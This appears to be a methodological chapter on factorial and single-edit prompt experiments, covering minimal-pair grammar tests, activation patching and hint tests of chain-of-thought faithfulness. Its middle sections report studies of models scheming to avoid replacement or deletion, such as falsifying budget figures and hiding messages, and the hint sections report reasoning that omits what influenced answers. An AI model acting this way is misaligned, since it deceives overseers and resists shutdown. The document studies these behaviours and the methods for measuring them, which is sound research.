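The regression includes an interaction between the system instruction and each kind of pressure. It leaves out the six possible interactions between pairs of pressures, so it assumes that an insult has the same effect on the log-odds with or without a demand for obedience. The data from the 32 combinations can be used to check that assumption.

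An interaction found in one prompt may change when someone rewords the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that some interactions between inputs were unstable across prompts even when the model's final answer stayed the same.

### Running only some of the combinations

Testing every combination of ten sentences, with each either included or left out, would take 1,024 prompts. A *fractional factorial design* reduces this number by running a balanced selection of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight of the sixteen combinations of four components meant to help a coding agent. Changing one component at a time would have required only five combinations, but it can't show whether two components help only when combined.

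The price of running a fraction is *aliasing*, which means that the selected runs can't tell certain effects apart. Suppose a tester adds a third factor to the example with the two languages, the word "please", and runs only four of the eight prompts:

| Question | *Reply in the other language* | "Please" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Absent | Present | English |
| French | Absent | Absent | French |
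| English | Present | Absent | French |
| French | Present | Present | English |

The averages from these four prompts are misleading, even though the design is balanced. Each factor takes each value twice, and every pair of values for two factors occurs once. But both replies to prompts without "please" are in French and both replies to prompts with it are in English, so the averages make it look as if "please" prevents French replies and the other two factors do nothing. In fact, the language depends on the other two factors and not on "please". The effect of "please" is aliased with the interaction between the other two factors in these prompts.

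Testing a larger fraction of the combinations avoids this mistake. The eight combinations in the coding-agent study keep each component's own effect separate from all interactions between pairs. Those interactions are still aliased with each other, so an apparent interaction between components 1 and 2 could really be one between 3 and 4.

Researchers who test only a fraction of the possible combinations usually assume that interactions among many factors are negligible. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*, a study of feedback to health professionals, ran 32 of the 64 combinations of six features and assumed that no interaction among four or more features mattered. AI research offers some support for such assumptions. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the design and training of small language models, using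 16 of 32 combinations, and found that the largest gains mostly combined, although smaller interactions also recurred in repeated runs. But there is no general reason to expect sentences in a prompt to behave like changes to a network's training.

When there are many candidate inputs, a study can usually test only a small fraction of their combinations. *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 instructions that might help a model solve arithmetic problems, with exactly three in each prompt. There are 455 ways to choose three, of which the study tests 21. Each prompt contains three pairs of instructions, so 21 prompts can cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The study can't detect interactions within the other 42 or more pairs, because they never appear together. This design is a sensible way to find a few instructions worth testing further, but it can't establish that their effects are additive.

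### What one-at-a-time plans do well

Frey collects some defenses of one-at-a-time experiments, which most statisticians regard as obsolete. In 1947, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician L. J. Savage objected that a factorial design uses observations on regions that may be of no interest. They argued that each stage of an experiment should depend on the results so far. In 1973, the statistician Cuthbert Daniel defended scientists who change one thing and look at the result before deciding what to do next. They learn quickly, and he reasoned that if this works for them, the effects they study must be at least three or four times as large as the random error in a single run.

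Frey also observed that when engineers at a farm equipment company planned a large set of experiments, they never finished more than half of them. In one case, they cancelled the rest after the third experiment produced a solution that met all their needs.

In the *adaptive* version of the method, the experimenter changes one factor, keeps the change if the output improves, undoes it if not, and goes on to the next factor. With $n$ factors this takes $n + 1$ runs. *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, 2003) compared this method with fractional factorial designs on 66 sets of results from published full factorial experiments. The comparison measured how much each method improved the output, not how precisely it estimated each effect. The adaptive method improved the output more on average if random error was less than about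 a quarter of the combined effects of the factors, or if interactions were more than about a quarter of them.

Surprisingly, interactions favour the adaptive method, even though it can't measure them. When interactions dominated and there was no random error, the adaptive method achieved 80% of the possible improvement and the fractional design achieved 39%. With mild interactions and the largest random error, the fractional design achieved 75% and the adaptive method 69%.

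The example with the two languages shows why. Suppose the aim is to get a reply in French, starting from an English question without the instruction. Changing the question to French works, so the experimenter keeps that change. Adding the instruction then turns the reply back into English, so the experimenter removes it. The search finds a prompt that works, even though both factors have an average effect of zero and those averages could not have guided it. The method can also get stuck. When the output requires two inputs together (AND), adding either one alone to an empty prompt does not help, so the experimenter keeps neither.

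Changing one input at a time suits someone who wants a working prompt and can clearly see the result of each change. It doesn't show which factors matter in general, because each decision depends on the factors already changed.

### Scenarios tuned to produce the behaviour

Safety researchers often search for a prompt in much the same way, except that they want one that makes the model misbehave. In *Propensity Inference*, a study of unsanctioned behaviour by Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the first scenarios typically produced no such behaviour, so the researchers changed them until it appeared. Some scenarios took about a dozen attempts or a substantial rewrite.

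They warn that a search like this can spoil the experiment that follows, a problem they call *circular analysis*. For example, a researcher might write a scenario in which an AI faces shutdown, adjust the details until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if threats have no general effect, because the researcher chose the other details to produce misbehaviour when the threat was present.

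Testing an input only in the prompt that produced the most misbehaviour can make the input seem to have a large effect when it has none on average. Suppose, for example, that every small change to a scenario gives a new rate of misbehaviour, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 20%, and that threats tend neither to raise nor to lower it. A researcher who tries ten versions with a threat and keeps the one with the highest rate will get about 18% on average. Removing the threat gives a new rate, which is 10% on average. The threat would therefore seem to account for about 8 percentage points, and changing the name of the company instead would seem to account for just as much.

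Sampling more responses wouldn't fix this, because the threat does raise the rate in that scenario. The mistake is expecting it to do the same in other scenarios. Reference edits would reveal the problem because they would also lower the rate.

As a different precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment to a scenario with randomly chosen factor values and on randomly chosen models. They tried to raise the average rate of misbehaviour, so no single combination got all the benefit of the tuning. This precaution is incomplete because they did not choose all values equally often. A conflict between the AI's goals and those of its users was present 75% of the time, and the AI faced replacement 50% of the time, because they expected more misbehaviour in those cases. The tuning therefore suited those conditions best, which would exaggerate the effects they expected to find. They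 acknowledge this bias but don't consider it a major limitation.

### Twelve factors in eleven simulated workplaces

Each of the eleven scenarios, called environments, gives the AI a job and an opportunity. In one, the AI sorts messages for a chief executive and could hide one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it filters spam and could discard a security alert about an AI. The eleven scenarios are variations on six basic situations.

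Six of the twelve factors are strategic, meaning they should matter to an AI that acts to protect its goals. They include a threat of replacement, a conflict of goals, and whether people will review the AI's actions. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to act independently or to avoid misaligned behaviour. Some factors have up to eight values, so a single environment has over seven million combinations. The researchers sampled combinations at random and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. GPT-5 judged that about 21% of the responses contained the behaviour.

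They then fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, $F_1$ to $F_{12}$ are the values of the factors, and $c_i(F_i)$ is what factor $i$ adds to the log-odds. In the analysis of the pooled data, each pair of a model and an environment had its own starting level $b$, but the factors' effects were the same for all pairs.

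The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict of goals, telling it to avoid unwanted actions, and telling it how independently to act. The six strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the regression could explain, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. This share was calculated as a Shapley value, with the strategic factors grouped as one input and the other six factors as another. The researchers found no clear trend in the share as models became more capable.

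Separate regressions for each of the 253 pairs of a model and an environment show how far the effects carry over. Statistically significant effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts were in the expected direction in 92% of cases. The direction was less consistent for threats, and even less consistent for human review and for whether the action would achieve anything.

The sizes of the effects varied much more. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this came from one environment, in which a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The latest Claude models in the study almost always complied when there was no conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, and asking may be harmless. After the researchers removed this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects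 of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models, while most other effects stayed about the same. More irrelevant material raised the rate in Anthropic's models but lowered it in Meta's.

GPT-5 showed the behaviour in only one of the eleven environments, so the other ten provide almost no evidence about which factors affect GPT-5.

The regression has no terms that combine two factors, so it assumes that a threat of replacement multiplies the odds by the same amount whether or not there is a goal conflict.

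Järviniemi and colleagues made one exploratory check for interactions. They tested whether the fact that an action would succeed had a larger effect when the AI had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or when it had particular instructions about reasoning, and found no significant interactions. They did not look further, because interactions are harder to measure, are probably smaller than the main effects, and would often average out across models and environments. A pooled regression would miss interactions that average out, but they could still matter in a single environment.

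The regression with twelve factors leaves a lot unexplained. For a few pairs of models and environments, the researchers estimated how well the best possible formula could predict the behaviour by collecting 30 responses to each of a sample of combinations. A regression that also included details specific to each environment captured roughly half of this predictable variation on average, and the one with twelve factors often captured much less. Interactions may explain part of the gap. In at least one case, the researchers think the cause was a random choice of documents that neither regression included.

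### Two causes that each explain almost everything

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects from changing single factors in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*. They count a run as scheming if the agent covertly takes a misaligned action. In one scenario, an agent reviews a budget and finds that the cheapest option is to delete the agent itself. Gemini 3 Pro falsified the figures in 3% of runs. After the researchers added a passage from the instructions of Comet, a commercial AI browser, the rate rose to 59%. From there, they changed the incentives:

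| Change to the scenario | Rate of scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| The agent no longer faces deletion | 3% |
| The agent's analysis no longer decides the outcome | 7% |
| All incentives to scheme are low | 1% |

Removing the threat of deletion took away 56 of the 59 percentage points, and removing the agent's influence took away 52. These effects can't be separate shares of the behaviour, because the threat would account for 95% of it and the influence for 88%, a total of 183%. The numbers make sense if the agent schemes mainly when it has both a reason to and a chance of success, just as the parcel prompt needs both of its facts.

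These rates imply an interaction in percentage points, even without a test that removes both the threat and the influence and nothing else. If $p$ is the rate with both removed, the interaction is $59 - 3 - 7 + p$, which is at least 49 points because $p$ can't be negative. There may be no interaction in log-odds. Removing the threat divides the odds by about 47 and removing the influence divides them by about 19, so without an interaction $p$ would be about 0.16%. The study used 100 runs for each condition, far too few to tell 0.16% from 1%. That is also too few to show that the threat matters more than the influence, since the 95% interval for the difference between 3% and 7% is about −2 to 10 points.

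The effect of the threat also depends on the passage from Comet. Without that passage, the rate was 3% even with strong incentives, so removing the threat could lower it by 3 points at most.

Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later increased scheming in some combinations of the other factors, even though it might seem likely to discourage it. The agent's written reasoning suggests that mentioning the later review drew its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet before the user read it.

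The warning about circular analysis applies here too, because the researchers chose the passage from Comet for raising the scheming rate enough to study. Most passages from commercial products left the rate close to zero. Many edits might lower a rate chosen for being high, and at least one edit unrelated to incentives did. Removing the agent's file-editing tool cut the rate from 59% to 7%, the same drop as removing its influence over the outcome. The agent didn't need that tool to scheme, since the rate was 63% with no tools at all. The drop after removing the agent's influence is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the agent was weighing whether its scheming would succeed.

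## What do minimal pairs show about what a model has learned?

An effect measured in one prompt may not hold in another, so researchers need many prompts that test the same rule to tell whether a model has learned it in general. Some of the largest collections of such prompts test grammar. An English present-tense verb has to agree with its subject in number, even when another noun is closer. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, "are" agrees with "keys". The singular "cabinet" is an *attractor*, a noun of the opposite number that stands between the subject and the verb.

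Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave language models openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms. A model passes if

$$P(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}) > P(\text{is} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet})$$

### Changing the context or comparing sentences

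This comparison doesn't change the input. The model reads one context, and the researcher compares two possible outputs. To find out whether the verb depends on "keys", the researcher has to change "keys" to "key" and see what happens to the probability of the same verb. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Context | "are" | "is" | Odds of "are" against "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
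| The key to the cabinet | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

This model fails the test because it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" when the subject is "keys". But changing "key" to "keys" makes "are" four times as probable and multiplies the odds by eight, so the model does respond to the subject's number. It also favours "is", perhaps because of "cabinet". Conversely, a model that favoured "are" after every subject would pass whenever the subject was plural, even if it did not respond to number at all.

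Most tests now compare the probabilities of two whole sentences. For *The cats are numerous* and *The cats is numerous*, the difference in log-probability has two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{are} \mid \text{The cats})}{P(\text{is} \mid \text{The cats})} + \log\frac{P(\text{numerous} \mid \text{The cats are})}{P(\text{numerous} \mid \text{The cats is})}$$

The part on the left compares two outputs in one context. The part on the right is a single-factor effect, but it measures how the verb affects the next word, not how the subject affects the verb. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that a model can assign a higher probability to the right sentence while assigning a higher probability to the wrong verb, if "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is".

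Of the ways to use minimal pairs, only one tests the effect of changing a single input: changing the context and checking how the model's prediction of the next word changes. Comparing whole sentences is popular because it works no matter where the two sentences differ, including in languages where the verb comes before the subject. Warstadt and colleagues found that the methods gave similar results on average, though one model did much worse on agreement when they compared whole sentences.

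### From one rule to 101 languages

The language model that Linzen and colleagues trained chose the wrong verb form only 6.78% of the time on sentences from Wikipedia, but most of those sentences were easy. Networks trained directly to predict the verb's number were wrong less than 5% of the time, even though they saw only the nouns before the verb. With several attractors before the verb, the language model did worse than chance. A Google model with about 2,000 times as many parameters was wrong 28.5% of the time after a single attractor.

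BLiMP extended the method to twelve areas of English grammar. It has 67 templates, and a program generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. When twenty people judged a sample, the majority agreed with the intended answer for 96.4% of pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and a model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

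Many languages now have similar tests. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) used grammatically annotated text to generate 128,321 agreement pairs in 101 languages. The best two of the 42 large models it tested averaged 90.2%, and several scored about 99% in English. In 14 languages, much smaller models trained only on that language did significantly better than all the large ones.

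Newer collections include *BLiMP-RO* (2026), with 493 validated pairs in Romanian, and *TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026), a Tatar set partly adapted from a Turkish one. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers words like "ever", which normally need a negative or similar context, in several languages. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) replaces pairs with sets of three noun forms, only one of which is correct. A model has to prefer the correct form to both of the others, so guessing succeeds a third of the time instead of half.

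Even in English, BLiMP covers only a limited part of syntax, according to *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what transformers know about syntax.

### From a preference to a rule

A high score shows that a model usually prefers the grammatical sentence. Concluding that it has learned the rule takes four further premises:

1. Speakers accept one sentence in each pair and reject the other.
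2. Nothing except the grammatical difference decides which sentence the model finds more probable.
3. No simpler rule would pick the same sentences.
4. The preference extends to words and sentences outside the test.

If all four are true, the model's preferences follow the rule.

The labels are sometimes wrong. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) examined the 348 BLiMP pairs that had each been judged by about twenty people. For 19 pairs (5.5%), no more than half of the judges chose the sentence BLiMP labels acceptable. For example, BLiMP labels "James is pleasant to flee from" acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable, but the judges split evenly.

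Using language models to check the labels can make this worse. When models chose between the sentences, they found only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, while a single human judge found 47%. Models also rejected many good pairs. Across BLiMP and a similar test in Quebec French, other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that people supported but one model's ratings flagged than on pairs that model accepted. Removing every flagged pair raised the tested models' scores by 5.6 points, because it removed pairs that exposed their mistakes. The remedy is to have several native speakers check each pair.

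A rule that holds in one language may be optional in another. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and usually does. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs matched in real text, and discarded the types of pair in which the supposedly wrong form was common. For Turkish, they kept number-agreement pairs only for singular subjects.

### What else makes a sentence probable

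People seldom write about several moons. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", an example from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They argue that a sentence's probability depends on how likely someone is to express its message, as well as on whether it is grammatical. Under some simplifying assumptions, if $s$ is a grammatical sentence with the message $m$, and $s'$ is the same message with one grammatical slip, then

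$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m) \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the small probability of a slip, and $A$ is a correction that they treat as constant. Subtracting one from the other removes $P(m)$, so the difference depends on the slip, not the message. This works only if both sentences have the same message. "The moon emerge" looks like a slip for "The moon emerges", so that pair is the fairer comparison.

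Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. On the English sets, their two models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. According to the theory, an unlikely message can make a grammatical sentence improbable, so probability can reflect grammar even if no single cut-off separates good sentences from bad ones. This answers critics who had argued that such a cut-off should exist if probability reflected grammar, but it doesn't show that the models know the grammar.

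Word frequency can decide which sentence a model prefers even when both express the same message. A model that prefers "chair" to "chairs" only because "chair" is more common will correctly prefer "that chair" to "that chairs", but will also prefer "those chair" to "those chairs". It will score 50% on a test that includes both pairs. Another way to control for frequency is to change a different word. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) describes two versions of BLiMP's plural-agreement pairs, one that changes the verb and keeps the subject, and one that does the reverse.

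Each extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so sentences with more tokens tend to get lower probabilities. Two sentences with the same number of words can still have different numbers of tokens. Jumelet and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose wrongly when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the incorrect one. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the penalty for length, but it can favour a long word whose later tokens are easy to predict. Using pairs with equal numbers of tokens avoids both problems.

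### Simpler rules that also pass

A model could choose verbs by looking at the nearest noun, or at the first noun in the sentence. Linzen and colleagues wrote prompts that can distinguish these rules from real agreement:

| Context | Correct next verb | Nearest noun predicts | First noun predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toys | Plural | Plural | Plural |
| The toys of the boy | Plural | Singular | Plural |
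| The toys that the boy | Singular | Singular | Plural |

Each simple rule gets two of the three right. Only a model that treats "of" and "that" differently gets all three, because the verb after "that the boy" must agree with "boy". A network trained specifically to predict the verb's number made no mistakes on 40 prompts with "of" and three mistakes on 40 with "that".

A model might also recognize plural nouns by the final *s* that most of them have. Irregular plurals such as "men" test this because they lack the *s*, and GPT-2 did less than 1.3 points worse on them than on regular plurals. Attractors lowered its accuracy on agreement much more, by 22 points.

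Warstadt and colleagues give an example of a high score that could mislead. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical, but "Brett knew that many waiters find" is not, because "what" stands for the missing object (the gap) after "find" and "that" doesn't. Four BLiMP templates test this contrast. The models mostly succeeded when the wrong sentence lacked a necessary gap, but failed when it had a gap that shouldn't be there. A researcher who tested only the first kind would have concluded that the models knew how the question word and the gap depend on each other.

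BLiMP generates its sentences from templates, which limits how well it can rule out shortcuts. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety, so a shortcut that works for one sentence from a template may work for hundreds.

Success on minimal pairs is much stronger evidence that a model has learned the grammar when the language is artificial. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to separate well-formed strings from minimally corrupted ones until the networks made no mistakes on the training or test strings. They argue that a network can get a perfect score only by learning the grammar. A model that scores 90% on English sentences could be using a shortcut that works that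 often.

### Words the model has rarely seen

Memorising which common words go together can't explain most of the success of the seven base models (models without further training as assistants) tested in *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026). *FreqBLiMP* rebuilt all 67 BLiMP templates with common, rare and very rare words, the last mostly occurring less than once in ten million words. The very rare words made sentences much less probable, but lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. In the sentences with very rare words, 86% of the related word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never appeared in a large corpus of American English.

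Accuracy on agreement mostly stayed the same or rose, but on one set of passive sentences it fell by 14 points, a difference the average doesn't show. To score "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" above "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", a model has to have learned that people can lug something but can't loll it, which doesn't follow from a general rule about passives.

People also did worse when the sentences used rare words. On eight templates where the models had declined, three native speakers chose the intended sentence 98% of the time with common words and 88% with very rare ones, excluding cases where they couldn't decide. When White and Arase kept only the items that at least two of the three speakers supported, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2, so some of the apparent weakness came from faulty or obscure items.

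A model can score low on minimal pairs even if it has learned the rule. The assistant version of Gemma 4 31B scored 58.9% when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities. They also put each sentence in a prompt that asked whether it was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of "Yes". On this test, which varies the input and measures one output, the same model scored 88.3%. Training a model as an assistant changes the probabilities it assigns to sentences, which can hide what it has learned about grammar. The prompt can also understate what a model has learned, because the model has to be able to interpret the question. A smaller base version of Gemma 4 scored 77.3% when tested by sentence probabilities and 52.9% with the prompt.

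### Using a pair to look inside the model

Another way to test for grammatical knowledge is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained one on ordinary sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe was more accurate than sentence probability on grammaticality in English and less accurate on plausibility, which suggests that the activations carry information about grammar in particular. The probe's advantage may depend on the method. According to *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), comparing probabilities within pairs generally works better than a probe with a fixed cut-off, although probes match it in larger models when they also compare pairs.

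A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use activation patching, which means copying activations from the model's run on one input in a pair into its run on the other.

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) uses patching on three tasks. In one, the prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the value of one field. In another, two people each suggest a place to go, and the model must name the person who wanted a particular place. The third asks for the first or last letter of a word. Each pair of prompts differs only in the keyword that determines the answer, such as "glyph" or "fruit". Combined versions require two steps, such as finding a value and then giving its first letter.

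For the pair with "glyph" and "fruit", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations at every layer. The answers should be "sigma" and "orange".
2. Run the "glyph" prompt again. At one layer, replace the activations at the keyword with those from the "fruit" prompt.
3. Let the later layers finish the calculation, and record whether the answer is now "orange".
4. Repeat this for every layer and many pairs, and calculate how often the answer switches at each layer.
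5. Find the layer where the switching rate drops, by fitting one flat line before the drop and another after it.

In symbols, the patched activations at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ are

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{fruit prompt}) & \text{if } i \text{ is part of the keyword} \\ h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{glyph prompt}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In three Llama models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, patching the keyword in the early layers often switched the answer, but patching it after a certain layer, called the onset, almost never did. Two-step tasks had their onset at about the same depth. In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the last token of the prompt had almost no effect before the onset and some effect after it, though never as much as patching the keyword in the early layers.

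Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the model switches from reading the instruction to carrying it out at the onset, but their measurements support only the narrower claim that later tokens already carry the information needed from the keyword by this layer. The fitting method also returns a single break even when the decline is gradual, so the shape of the curve matters as much as the reported layer.

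In the control, patching words from the content, such as the list of fields, did not switch the answer at any layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these models read from left to right and the content comes before the keyword. The activations at the content words are therefore identical in both runs, so copying them changes nothing.

### What patching adds and what it inherits

Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only in the keyword's embedding, so patching that embedding is the same as typing the other keyword. This input test shows that "fruit" changes the answer. Patching further into the model shows that it carries the difference at the keyword in early layers and partly at the last token in later ones.

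Patching can also test part of an activation. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". They searched for a single direction in the activations along which a swap would change the verb. A direction found in one language also worked in others, especially those with similar syntax. It worked much less well when unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", replaced the verbs. This is evidence that the models represent number in a way that isn't tied to particular words, but it doesn't show how they pick out the subject, because the pairs vary the subject's number and not which noun is the subject.

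Patching can't show where a model processes something that is the same in both prompts. In the task with the glyph and the fruit, both prompts contain the instruction to return the value of the requested field, so the experiment can't show where the model processes that instruction. Patching also has the same problem as compound edits, because it carries over any other difference between "glyph" and "fruit". It can miss redundant components, and copying activations in the opposite direction can give a different result.

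The field and the answer also change together in these pairs. Because the list comes before the keyword, the model could look up "orange" at the keyword and pass on the answer instead of the instruction. Patching the keyword would produce "orange" in either case, but a different pair could separate the two explanations. With keyword activations from a prompt that listed "fruit: mango", the patched model would answer "orange" if they carried the instruction and "mango" if they already carried the answer.

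## Can single edits check an explanation of a model's behaviour?

The prompt with "mango" distinguishes between two explanations because they predict different answers to it. Researchers can test explanations written in ordinary language the same way. If someone says a model misread some code because of its variable names, renaming the variables should remove the mistake. If the mistake remains, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

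Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property *counterfactual simulatability*: how well someone who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to related inputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. The *precision* of an explanation $e$ is the share of such predictions that come true:

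$$\text{precision}(e) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = f(x')\right]$$

Here $C$ is a set of related inputs for which the explanation lets a reader predict the model's answer, $h_e(x')$ is that prediction, and $f(x')$ is the actual answer.

Readers of GPT-4's explanations predicted 81% to 84% of its answers to yes-or-no questions, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because few people there eat pork, then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. Explanations that people rated as more plausible did not help readers predict answers better, with a correlation of about 0.01.

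Precision doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted the same answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor $P$ guess twice:

$$\hat y^{(1)} = P(x, y, x') \qquad \hat y^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x')$$

Both guesses use the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the new input $x'$, but only the second uses the explanation. The gain in accuracy is the explanation's *uplift*. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-phase design with people and language models as predictors.

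### Planting a hint and reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To find out whether this text mentions what influenced the answer, researchers plant an influence themselves:

1. Run the model on a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Add a hint that suggests a different answer, such as a professor's opinion, and run the model again.
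3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that cues such as suggested answers changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

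Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%. Young suggests its score was higher than in 2025 because the hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, though the model may also have changed.

The scoring method also made a large difference. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any match with a list of key phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

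| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| Hidden data list this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| A stolen answer key lists this answer | 79% | 88% |

In the cases with the professor's opinion, the model's reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge accepted only about half of these mentions as an explanation of the model's answer.

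Step 3 can also include answers that switched by chance rather than because of the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model that is nearly split between two answers may give a different one on a second run, even at temperature zero. Suppose 2% of answers would switch to the suggested option on any second run. Only 650 of 5,976 answers (11%) switched with the hint about the model's earlier answer, so chance would account for nearly one in five of those switches. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate, but the test would count it as a failure. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, because the model is unlikely to produce the suggested wrong answer by chance.

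### What missing hints say about the reasoning

When a hint changes a model's answer but the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, anyone who relies on the reasoning will miss something that affected the answer. This is a serious problem for people who monitor models this way. The rest of the reasoning may still have affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. To test this, they sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the hint. With $n$ responses that switched to the suggested answer, $c$ of which mention the hint, this chance is

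$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

It reached nearly 90% at $k = 16$ for a small Gemma model with a professor's hint, but barely rose in the small models when the hint was in hidden data or a pattern of black squares.

The increase is weak evidence for their view, because the chance of at least one mention rises with $k$ as long as responses sometimes mention the hint. If each response does so 10% of the time, 16 responses will include at least one mention 81% of the time, but someone reading a single response would still find no mention 90% of the time. The model that judged whether a response mentioned the hint was also unreliable, because only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Sampling more responses gives it more chances to report a false mention.

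Their second experiment is more informative. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the suggested answer given the prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$. A subscript $h$ marks the prompt with the hint and the reasoning written in response to it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The indirect effect is measured by pasting the reasoning written with the hint into the prompt without the hint. Reasoning written with the professor's hint raised the average probability of the suggested answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though it did not mention the hint. The reasoning therefore affected the answer and didn't just justify it afterwards. But a misleading argument for the professor's answer would have the same effect, and someone reading it still wouldn't learn about the professor's hint.

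The usual acknowledgment rate includes only cases where the answer switched, so a model that credited the hint every time would score 100%. To detect when a model wrongly credits the hint, a test also needs cases where the hint made no difference.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In hint tests, the researcher knows the cause in advance. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations of behaviour that arises in ordinary use. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

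1. **Sample.** Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
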